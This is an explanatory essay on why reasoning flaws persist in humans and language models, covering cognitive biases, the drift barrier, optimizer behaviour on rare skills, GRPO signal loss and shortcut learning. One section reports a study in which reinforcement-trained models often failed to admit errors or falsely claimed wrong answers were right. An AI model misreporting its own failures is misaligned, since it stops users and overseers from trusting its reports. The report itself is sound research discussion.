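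Both accounts can often explain the same result. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, used a rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62% of people chose the right cards. When people were told that the rule had lapsed and were asked who had followed it anyway, only 15% chose the right cards, and 71% chose the cards for the traveller to East Africa and the immunised person. The cheater account predicts a drop, because nobody can cheat on a lapsed rule. The relevance account also predicts which wrong cards people choose, because the relevant people are now those who had an unnecessary injection.

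In 2000, Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied that a specialised ability should override a general one when both apply. In new experiments, they asked people directly which cards might reveal a cheater. Sperber and Girotto objected that this only tests whether people can follow an instruction. With the same kind of question, 68% could pick out possible cheaters, 73% possible gliders (flying vehicles with no engine), and 91% possible non-Italian foods, an arbitrary category.

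The effects of benefit and intention are harder for the relevance account to explain. An accident, or a broken rule about garbage, may simply matter less to the reader, but that explanation is easier to give once the results are known. Separate evidence comes from R.M., a patient with brain damage who scored 70% on rules about safety precautions but only 39% on bargains. Healthy people scored about 70% on both. This suggests that the adult brain handles the two kinds of rule at least partly separately. However, R.M. is a single case, and a separate system need not be an evolved one. For example, brain damage can destroy the ability to read while sparing speech, yet reading is too recent for natural selection to have built a system for it.

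Critics have long complained that evolutionary explanations are hard to test. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared many of them to Kipling's *Just So Stories*, because a clever author can invent a past advantage for almost any trait. Cosmides and Tooby can fairly reply that they predicted the effects of benefit and intention in advance and could have been wrong. But their experiments test how the mind works now, and a learned ability with the same features would produce the same results. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that content also affects reasoning in language models, which have no evolutionary past, although they learned from human writing.

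Sperber and Girotto also regard the human ability to understand speakers as an evolved specialisation, so both sides credit natural selection with some specialised ability. There is strong evidence that people reason better about some subjects than others, but it remains an open question whether they evolved a mechanism specifically for catching cheaters.

### Judging probabilities

From the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people often judge probability by mental shortcuts, such as how well a description fits a stereotype. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) reviews the best-known results. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. They then ranked statements about her by probability. Among people with no statistical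 training, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This is called the conjunction error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the combination cannot be more probable. Among graduate students of decision science at Stanford, 85% made the same mistake.

People also tend to neglect base rates, which are the overall frequencies of the things they are judging. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. When people had no description to go on, they correctly said that a randomly chosen person had a 30% or 70% chance of being an engineer, depending on their group. When they read a description of a well-liked man of high ability, the typical answer in both groups was 50%, even though the description said nothing useful about his job and so gave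 them no reason to ignore the proportions.

Base-rate neglect can affect medical decisions. Staff and students at Harvard Medical School considered a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is

(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

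or about 2%. Only 18% of them gave an answer close to that, while 45% said 95%.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argued that such problems present information in a form the mind didn't evolve to handle. Our ancestors could learn that 5 of their last 20 hunts in a certain canyon had succeeded, but they never met a percentage or the probability of a single event. Cosmides and Tooby tested the idea by rewriting the medical problem. Out of every 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive. How many of those who test positive have the disease? The answer, about 1 in 51, is now fairly easy to see. With the original wording, 12% of Stanford students had solved the problem, and with the new wording 76% did. Similarly, when Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 200 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers,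 the error rate fell from 91% to 22%.

The gain is usually much smaller than in the Stanford experiment. McDowell and Jacobs pooled the results of 35 papers in 2017 and found average success rates of about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, the technical name for counts like these. Counts also don't always prevent the conjunction error. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "-ing", and how many have "n" as their second-to-last letter. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of, so the typical estimate for them was about three times higher, even though every such word also has "n" in that position.

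These results led to a long debate about whether people are rational. The pessimistic view, which Samuels and colleagues call "bleak", is that people make these errors because they lack the right rules for reasoning about probability. Samuels and colleagues add that Kahneman and Tversky may not have held this view. The most optimistic view is that people have good rules but the experiments don't prompt them to use them.

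Samuels and colleagues reject both extremes. People's success with counts shows that they have some sound ways of reasoning about probability, but regularly using the wrong method for a problem is itself a flaw in reasoning. This is a good answer to the optimists, because a doctor who would have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently still misjudges the patient's risk.

### Why selection leaves flaws in place

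Some philosophers have argued that evolution must have made people broadly rational, since animals with false beliefs tend to die young. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich rejected this argument's assumptions that natural selection produces the best possible design and that the best design for leaving offspring is the most rational one. Selection can work only with the variants that exist, and chance can remove good ones, especially in small populations. Even if selection did produce the best design for leaving offspring, that design would not always be the most accurate, because accurate reasoning can take too much time and energy. An animal that wrongly avoids many harmless foods may also outlive one that judges food more accurately but is occasionally poisoned.

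Stich's argument shows that natural selection does not guarantee rationality, but it does not show that people are irrational. Selection could still have made people good at judgements that their ancestors made often and that greatly affected survival. There are at least four possible reasons why selection left the flaws that people do have.

Evolution modifies what already exists, and every intermediate version has to work well enough to survive. In his 2008 book *Kluge*, the psychologist Gary Marcus called the result a "kluge", an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works. His example from the body is the human spine, which evolution adapted from the spine of four-legged animals and which gives many people back pain.

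Marcus argues that human memory has a similar history. People recall things by association, rather than by address as a computer can, so a belief tends to bring to mind examples that fit it. This could explain why people, like Claude, do badly at guessing the rule behind a number sequence. *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* describes Wason's original version, in which the sequence was 2-4-6. Most people tested only sequences of even numbers and never discovered that any increasing numbers fit the rule.

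If a flaw comes from an awkward design, it should persist when people have plenty of time, good incentives and a familiar problem. It should also appear in other tasks that use the same old brain mechanisms, and perhaps in related species. The weakness of this explanation is that it assumes a better design was possible without greater drawbacks, which is very hard to establish for a brain.

Natural selection can preserve an error that raises fitness, such as a tendency to see danger where there is none when missing a real danger would do more harm. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a social version of this explanation in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), arguing that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments. Someone trying to win an argument benefits from finding support only for their own side. If Mercier and Sperber are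 right, people will be biased when they defend their own views and more critical when they judge someone else's.

There is good evidence for this pattern. In 2016, Mercier and colleagues showed some people their own earlier arguments as if they were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the arguments. Groups also do much better than individuals on Wason's card puzzle. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students solved it alone, while 75% of groups did. However, groups would also do well if one member found the answer and could easily show the others why it was right, regardless of what reasoning evolved for. Stronger evidence that a bias was beneficial would be an error that leans in the beneficial direction and changes when the benefit changes.

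**A trade-off with time or energy.** The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an animal that thinks for too long may lose its meal or become one. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed this idea in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They look for the way of thinking that maximises

expected value of the result − cost of the thinking

and compare it with what people do. For example, suppose that a first guess is wrong by 32 units, that each step of thought halves the error, and that a step costs as much as 3 units of error. The total cost is 32 with no thought, then 19, 14, 13 and 14 after one to four steps. The best policy is to stop after three steps, when the answer is still off by 4 units in the direction of the first guess. Such a policy produces a consistent bias, although no other policy would do better overall.

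One such bias is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a starting number. The trade-off account predicts that people will move further from that number when the penalty for errors is larger, and less far when the penalty for taking time is larger. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found both effects in experiments published in 2018. But incentives did not reduce overconfidence in the studies that Samuels and colleagues review, which offered money or French champagne for accuracy. The trade-off account also becomes hard to refute if researchers can decide how much time and effort thinking takes after seeing the results, so they need to measure these separately.

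A way of reasoning may have worked well in the past and fail now because conditions have changed. Gigerenzer explains base-rate neglect this way. His account predicts that people will reason better when information comes in the form our ancestors encountered, as counts of cases instead of percentages, even with no extra time or reward. People do reason better with counts, but this could be because counts also make the arithmetic easier. A better test would compare formats that need equally simple arithmetic and differ only in whether our ancestors would have encountered them.

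One experiment is particularly hard to explain with the mismatch account. Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people diagnose 250 patients one at a time, with feedback after each guess. Learning from a series of cases is much closer to ancestral experience than reading a word problem. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet people largely ignored the difference.

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same flaw. For example, people may neglect base rates partly because percentages are unfamiliar and partly because a vivid description is quicker to use. An experiment that changes only the wording cannot measure the second cause.

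### Corrections that did not come from genes

People owe much of what they now do well to culture. In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game of chance, a problem that had defeated earlier mathematicians. Their letters helped found probability theory. Today many teenagers can solve the same problem at school. Fewer than 20 generations separate them from Pascal, far too few for genetic change to explain the improvement.

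Schooling may even affect whether people accept the premises of a logic puzzle. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia in the early 1930s. He told them that all bears in the Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Unschooled villagers often replied that they had never been there and couldn't say. Those with even a little schooling usually concluded that the bears were white. The unschooled villagers may have been able to make the inference but thought it pointless to reason about bears that nobody present had seen.

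Teaching helps with some flaws more than others. Cosmides and Tooby cite research in which students who had just finished a university logic course did no better on Wason's task than students who hadn't taken one. But Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found in 1988 that graduate training in psychology, which involves a lot of statistics, greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while training in chemistry did not.

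Other tools compensate for a flaw without changing the person who has it. People can write down a long calculation so that they or somebody else can check it. In a blinded medical trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and neither doctors nor patients know who received it until the end. The doctors may be as hopeful about the drug as ever, but their hopes have little chance to affect the comparison. Courts use one-sided reasoning by giving each side a lawyer and having a judge or jury decide.

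The underlying tendency often remains after a person has learned the right answer. Gould knew that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, but wrote that "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", insisting otherwise.

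## Flaws that are too rare or too cheap to be removed

Some flaws in human reasoning may have lasted because they did people very little harm. Luck largely decides which animals breed, so natural selection can act only on fitness differences large enough to stand out from that luck. Model training has similar limits, although their causes differ between stages.

### The drift barrier

A new mutation begins as one copy in one individual. Over the generations it either dies out or spreads until every member of the species carries it, which biologists call fixation. Chance matters throughout, because a carrier may drown in a flood or happen not to pass the mutation on. In 1962 Kimura published a formula for the probability of fixation. For species with two copies of each gene, such as humans, it is

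(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage that each copy of the mutation gives. If s is 0.001, each copy raises fitness by 0.1%. A neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness, reaches fixation with probability 1/(2N), because it starts as one of 2N copies and none of them has an advantage.

In a population of 10,000, the formula gives these results:

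| Advantage of the mutation (s) | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 40 times as likely |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 4 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.006% | 1.2 times |
| 0 | 0.005% | the same |
| −0.00001 | 0.004% | 0.8 times |
| −0.001 | practically zero | practically never |

Even a mutation with an advantage of 0.1% dies out 99.8% of the time. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, explain that most losses happen in the first few generations, when only a few copies exist. About 37% of new mutations disappear in the first generation alone. The formula assumes a constant population size, but Joshi and colleagues show that a helpful mutation can spread much more often if it also allows the population to grow.

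With an advantage of 0.00001, the outcome is almost entirely luck. A mutation that harms its carriers by the same amount reaches fixation two-thirds as often as one that helps them. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, put the limit for species like ours at

1 / (2Nₑ)

and call it the drift barrier. Selection cannot reliably remove a harmful variant whose disadvantage is smaller than this. Nₑ is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with equally strong drift. It is usually far below the actual number of individuals. Geneticists often put it at about 10,000 for humans over most of their history, which gives a barrier of 0.00005. The table shows that the change around this value is gradual.

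We can compare the amount by which a flaw reduces average fitness with the barrier. The earlier example, a flaw that halves the number of offspring in one life in 1,000, reduces average fitness by 0.0005, which is ten times the barrier. If it arises in only one life in 100,000, the reduction is a tenth of the barrier. Even a mistake that always kills people before they have children falls below the barrier if fewer than 1 in 20,000 people ever make it.

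Selection can also fail to remove a fairly harmful flaw if many genes contribute to it. Suppose that 100 gene variants contribute equally to the flaw that reduces fitness by 0.0005. Each variant then reduces fitness by only 0.000005, so selection barely affects how often any one of them spreads, even though their combined effect is well above the barrier.

Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, worked out how this affects a trait in the long run. They simulated asexual populations in which up to 10,000 places in the genome each raised or lowered a trait, and fitness was highest at one ideal value. In simplified notation, the trait's long-run average is approximately

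(w × ideal value + value under mutation alone) / (w + 1)

The weight w measures how strong selection is compared with drift and mutation, and it grows with the effective population size. Suppose that a trait's ideal value is 100 and that mutation alone would produce 50. If w is 9, the trait averages 95. In a population with a tenth of the effective size, w is 0.9 and the trait averages about 74, although selection still favours 100. Two species can therefore differ in how good they are at something even if both have always needed it equally.

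How strongly selection favours a slightly fitter state depends on population size. Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, gives effective population sizes (Nₑ) of around 100,000 for multicellular species and around a billion for bacteria. In his model, if mutation favours no state over another, the time a population spends in a state is proportional to its mean fitness in that state raised to the power 2Nₑ. A population of 100,000 would therefore spend about 7 times as long in a state with 0.001% higher fitness as in the alternative, while a population of a billion would spend almost no time in the alternative.

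Lynch and colleagues looked for signs of the barrier in the maximum growth rates of nearly 1,000 species. Among animals and other complex-celled organisms that feed on organic matter, a species with 100 times the body mass grows about 60% more slowly. Theories based on physical limits, such as the surface area available for taking in food, predict a drop of roughly 70–80%. Lynch and colleagues suggest that larger organisms grow more slowly because their smaller populations allow slightly harmful mutations to build up. This evidence is indirect, because large and small species differ in many other ways, and the failure of the physical theories does not establish that drift is the cause.

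Nobody has measured the drift barrier for a human reasoning flaw. The theory makes it very likely that some flaws fall below the barrier, but doesn't show which ones. It suggests that these flaws made little difference to our ancestors' survival or reproduction, even if they matter a lot now.

Traits that selection does not affect still change. In a population of N organisms with two copies of each gene, if each copy has a chance u of a neutral mutation per generation, 2N × u such mutations appear each generation. Each has a probability of 1/(2N) of spreading to the whole population, so an average of u mutations per generation do so, whatever the population's size. This random change is called neutral drift, and something like it happens in model training.

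### Why rare cases take longer to learn

The drift barrier exists because populations are finite. Gradient descent has no population, and an exact gradient would include even the rarest kind of case. But rare cases have a small effect on the weights, because the average loss counts each kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs.

Suppose a model needs a skill in a share *p* of its training examples. Let *u* be the part of the skill it still lacks, starting at 1, and let the loss on those examples be *u*². The skill contributes *p* × *u*² to the average loss, with a slope of 2*pu*. At a learning rate of η, each step removes a fraction 2η*p* of what the model still lacks. If η is 0.05 and the model needs the skill in one example in 10, each step removes 1%, and the model has learned half the skill after about 69 steps. If it needs the skill in one example in 10,000, learning half takes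 about 69,000 steps. The model would eventually learn the skill, but training may end first.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to explain why larger training runs produce better models at a predictable rate. They proposed that a model's ability consists of many separate skills, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. They assumed that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to *k*^(−1.4), the 100th skill takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first. Training for ten times as long would then give the model only about five times as many skills.

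Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 small puzzles that occurred with frequencies of this kind. Networks learned the puzzles roughly from most to least frequent, and picked up each one fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models was more tentative. Most predictions improved at several model sizes, which suggests that they depend on several skills. A rare reasoning skill in a real model may therefore build partly on common ones.

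The 1/*p* rule fits plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. These adjust each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still change by large steps.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how models learn rare skills under plain gradient descent, Adam and sign descent. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. At first, the common skill determines the direction of nearly every weight. Once the model has learned that skill, the gradient from that skill shrinks, and the rare skill determines the directions instead. In the simplest version of their theory, the domino model, skills are learned strictly one after another, like falling dominoes.

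With two skills, plain gradient descent learned the rare one in a time roughly proportional to 1/*p*. Sign descent took at most about twice as long to learn the rare skill as the common one, no matter how rare it was. Adam was between the two. In an experiment with a small network trained by Adam, a puzzle that was ten times rarer took only about twice as long to learn.

Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the share of the learning that goes to each skill:

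*pu* / (total of *pu* over all skills + *c*)

Here *c* stands for the part of training that noise wastes, which is larger when each step uses fewer examples. If *c* is 0.001 and two skills have frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, the rare skill gets about 5% of the learning at first and 98% once the model has mastered the common one. But a skill with a frequency of 0.00001 would get only about 1%, even with nothing else left to learn. The formula therefore implies that noise brings back much of the disadvantage for very rare skills.

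Yadav, Xie and Li (2026), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, proved a similar result for a very simple language model that learns only how common each token is. They assumed that the *k*-th most common token appears with frequency proportional to 1/*k*, which is roughly true of human language. Under plain gradient descent, the number of steps needed grows almost in proportion to the number of different tokens. Their upper limit for sign descent grows only with the square of the logarithm of that number. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the steps for gradient descent by nearly 100 and the limit for sign descent by less than 3. Noise from small batches weakens the guarantee, and the proof does not cover Adam.

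Adaptive optimizers can also introduce an error. Training slightly lowers a rare token's probability when the token is absent from a batch, and raises it a lot when the token appears. Under plain gradient descent, these changes balance when the probability matches the token's true frequency. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which is largest just after the token appears. This shrinks the large upward steps more than the small downward ones.

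Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, calculated the result for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, when a token appears at regular intervals. The model settles on a probability that is approximately the true frequency multiplied by

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂) / (*q* × B)

Here *q* is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ sets how long past gradients affect the running average. The model gives the token 77% of the probability it should have when κ is 1, 22% when κ is 5, and 3% when κ is 10. A lower learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

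Kar trained a small language model using Adam with a β₂ of 0.95, and the model typically predicted the rarest tokens at about 7% of their true frequency. Raising β₂ to 0.999 brought this to about 94%. The problem is probably small in large pretraining runs, because with a β₂ of 0.95 and 4 million tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. It could matter more in fine-tuning, where batches are much smaller.

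Adaptive optimizers therefore greatly reduce the disadvantage of moderately rare cases, but they do not guarantee that a model learns very rare ones properly. These studies deal with single tokens and artificial skills. Correcting a reasoning flaw changes weights that also serve other cases, which could speed up or slow down the correction. For example, practising ordinary arithmetic may reduce a model's mistakes in an unusual number format, an effect that the simple models of training leave out.

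### When every rollout gets the same reward

Reinforcement learning adds a different obstacle. The common method that compares several attempts at the same task, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each one by

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. With a pass rate of *r* and *G* attempts per group, the chance of this is *r*^*G* + (1 − *r*)^*G*.

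| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | practically 0% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

The formula gives the same figure for pass rates of 99% and 1%, but they affect a flaw very differently. At a 99% pass rate, nearly every failure is in a group that also has successes, so training can use it. GRPO even strengthens the correction, because one failure in a group of eight gets a score of about −2.6, while each success gets only about +0.4. The flaw is corrected slowly only because it seldom causes a failure. At a 1% pass rate, about 93% of the failures are in groups where every attempt failed, so they produce no correction.

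In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a model is trained on a standard set of mathematics problems with groups of eight attempts. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced groups in which every attempt received the same reward, wasting more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The count includes both groups that were all right and groups that were all wrong. The rise probably reflects tasks that the model had learned to solve every time, in which case training became less efficient at finding the remaining mistakes.

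A rare way of solving a problem can also lose its training signal. Suppose a model has two methods that usually pass, one sound and one slightly flawed. The reward is the same when either passes, so the method the model already uses more often gets more reinforcement. The model then uses that method even more, and the other becomes rarer.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified model of training, a correct solution's chance of appearing in an attempt and its average effect on the weights both approach zero as the solution becomes rare. If an AI model uses a method in one attempt in 1,000, about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain it, and at one attempt in 100,000, about 0.008% will. A method that has almost disappeared is therefore very hard to bring back with the same training.

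They also measured the effect on problems with many right answers. For some problems, the results themselves had to differ, such as different ways to colour a network so that no two linked points match. For others, different routes to the same result counted as different solutions. After reinforcement learning, a model with 3 billion weights produced less varied correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. Of 128 programming problems, it could solve 73 in more than one way before the training and as few as 22 afterwards. Current commercial models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every network correctly, but eight attempts at the same network produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

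A model that always gives the same correct answer may be reasoning well, but its one remaining method could fail in a rare situation that a lost method could have handled. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not test for such failures, but they found that storing an example of each correct solution and training on it again preserved variety and raised accuracy.

### Flaws that appear only after release

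A flaw can be too rare to show up in training or testing but still affect many users. Suppose that it causes a failure in a share ε of cases, and that test cases are drawn at random from the same kinds of case as real use. The chance that it is absent from *m* tests but appears at least once in N uses is approximately

e^(−*m*ε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

where N now stands for the number of uses. Take a flaw that arises in one case in a million, with 100,000 tests and 10 million uses. The chance that testing misses it is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and it is almost certain to appear in use, about ten times on average. The whole expression is therefore about 90%.

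The same calculation applies to training. If a model trains on 100,000 tasks and a flaw arises in one task in a million, there is a 90% chance that the flaw never appears during training. Gradient descent then has no failure to correct, whichever optimizer the developers choose.

Testing can catch much rarer flaws, but only with far more tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw, developers need about 3/ε tests, or 3 million for the flaw in this example. The flaws most likely to surprise them are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to appear in use, which here means roughly between one case in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

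*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chatbot that wrongly complies with one request in 100 million. A million tests would probably miss the problem, but ten billion uses would contain about 100 failures. The paper examines a way to predict such failures without observing any. Testers measure how close the model comes to failing on each test, then use the closest cases to estimate how bad the worst case in use will be.

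They tried this on real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the method underestimated the highest risk among the prompts it had not been given. One reason it can fail is that the tests may not include some rare kind of prompt, and common prompts may carry little information about it. The experiment concerned offensive language, but the same difficulty would affect predictions of rare reasoning failures.

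The formula is also optimistic if people use a model in ways the tests did not cover. For example, a reasoning flaw that appears only with an old system of measurement may be extremely rare in a general test, but a historian who works with that system every day could run into it repeatedly.

### Behaviour that the reward leaves alone

Some behaviour is common in training but does not affect the reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether models report that they have failed to solve a problem. The task was to combine four numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. They took a model of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to report failures and trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on solving the task and not on honest reporting.

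They repeated the training 20 times, changing only the random choices. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When a model did not admit a failure, it either said nothing about it or claimed its wrong answer was right. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the success rate.

On average, the models admitted 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before reinforcement learning. Ten admitted more than the original model and ten admitted less. This looks much like neutral drift, in which separate populations change in different directions from the same starting point.

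Very small differences in training could greatly change how often the model admitted failure. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the random choices fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces. This makes no mathematical difference to the training, but it changes how the computer rounds numbers. Across six versions, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85%, while the success rate stayed between 33% and 46%. Repeating a run with exactly the same settings produced an identical model every time.

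The differences could also arise in the second half of training. Feng and colleagues trained a model halfway, then finished the training ten times from that point with different random choices. The final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and most of the others were much narrower.

A control experiment showed the same instability in a phrase unrelated to admitting failure. Feng and colleagues taught a model to use "Thanks for the question" in some responses, without any rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. They then added a rule that the model should begin with the phrase when the prompt ended in one marker and leave it out when the prompt ended in another. This made the phrase's use stable, with 19 of 20 runs still following the rule perfectly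 at the end of training.

The comparison with neutral drift is inexact because the reward indirectly affects admissions of failure. An admission usually comes at the end of a failed attempt, so training makes its tokens less likely along with the rest of the attempt. In a small pilot experiment, protecting those tokens from this effect raised the rate of admission by 19 percentage points. Larger experiments did not show that this protection reliably reduced the differences between runs, so the indirect effect explains little of that variation.

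Many different models can fit the training requirements equally well but behave differently in other respects. In 2022 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this wider problem underspecification. They found that image classifiers and medical models that differed only in their random starting points could do equally well on ordinary tests but perform differently on harder ones. A good score therefore doesn't show which of the possible models training has produced.

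Feng and colleagues measured whether models report their errors, which is different from how they reason. A model that doesn't report a mistake may or may not have noticed it. Reasoning habits that don't affect the reward plausibly vary in the same way, but these experiments do not test that. The spread was even wider in another model of about the same size, but smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi families did not find one as wide. In a model with 7 billion weights, admissions still varied a lot, but so did success at the task.

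Feng and colleagues reduced the spread by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts. Across 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model, the standard deviation in admission of failure fell from 0.189 to 0.089. The success rate also fell, by about 6 percentage points on the number task and 8 on a shortest-path task. Slower learning explained part of the reduction in spread, since unpenalised models with the same average success rate as the penalised ones had a standard deviation of 0.139.

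The larger model responded better. Across 19 pairs of runs, the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09 and raised success by about 7 percentage points. The share of failures falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%. The penalty works by preserving what a model already does, so it would probably also preserve a reasoning flaw the model had before reinforcement learning.

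## Shortcuts that work in training and fail elsewhere

Training can leave a flaw even in a skill that a model uses all the time. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass under them, which works as long as nearly every cow in its training pictures stands on grass. This shortcut causes very few errors in training because the cases where it fails hardly ever come up.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. Animals also use shortcuts. Rats in one maze seemed to distinguish subtle colours, but they have very poor colour vision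 and were telling the paints apart by smell.

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of the same data they trained it on. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The training pictures fitted at least three rules, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, and nothing in them showed which rule the researchers wanted.

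### How a cheap rule keeps a model from learning a better one

A model often learns and relies on only some of the rules that fit its training data, because the training signal fades once any one rule gives the right answers.

The usual loss for a choice between two answers, called the logistic loss, shows why. Let P be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The margin, *m*, is ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when the model is undecided and rises as it becomes more confident of the right answer. Then

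loss = ln(1 + e^(−*m*))

push = 1 / (1 + e^*m*) = 1 − P

The push is how fast the loss falls as the margin rises. It multiplies every change that the example makes to the weights.

| Margin (*m*) | Probability of the right answer | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

If a shortcut alone brings the margin to 5, the push is about 75 times weaker than at the start. This applies to every feature of the example, including a sounder one that the model has barely begun to use. (A feature is any property of the input that could help with the answer.)

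Suppose a simple model multiplies each of two features by a weight that starts at zero, then adds the results. Both features always point to the right answer in training, but the shortcut has strength 10 and the sound feature has strength 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the feature's strength, so the shortcut's weight grows 10 times as fast, and its contribution to the margin grows 100 times as fast. When the margin reaches 5, about 4.95 of it comes from the shortcut and 0.05 from the sound feature.

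If the shortcut then points the wrong way in a new case, the margin is −4.95 + 0.05 = −4.9, and the right answer gets a probability of less than 1%. Longer training would not help, because the ratio of 100 to 1 never changes. Without the shortcut, the same model would have learned the sound feature, only more slowly.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks (2018)* named this effect "gradient starvation" and described it in a simplified setting, where a frequent feature slowed the learning of a less frequent one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated it with two groups of points on a plane. The network used both coordinates when separating the groups required a curved boundary. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard techniques against overfitting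 did not change this.

Networks also tend to rely on the simplest feature available, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on data where one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while their performance stayed perfect when all the complex ones were scrambled. Many of these demonstrations used partly artificial images, in which researchers could easily say what counted as a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

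These examples involve small networks and tidy problems. Real shortcuts are seldom right every time, so training usually still gives the model some push towards a better rule. But in general, that push weakens as the model gets more answers right. In pretraining, a token that a language model already predicts with 99% probability produces only a hundredth of the maximum push. In reinforcement learning, a group of attempts produces no push if they all pass.

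### Taxi routes without a street map

A model can make excellent predictions without the knowledge that people would need to make them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. The networks never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

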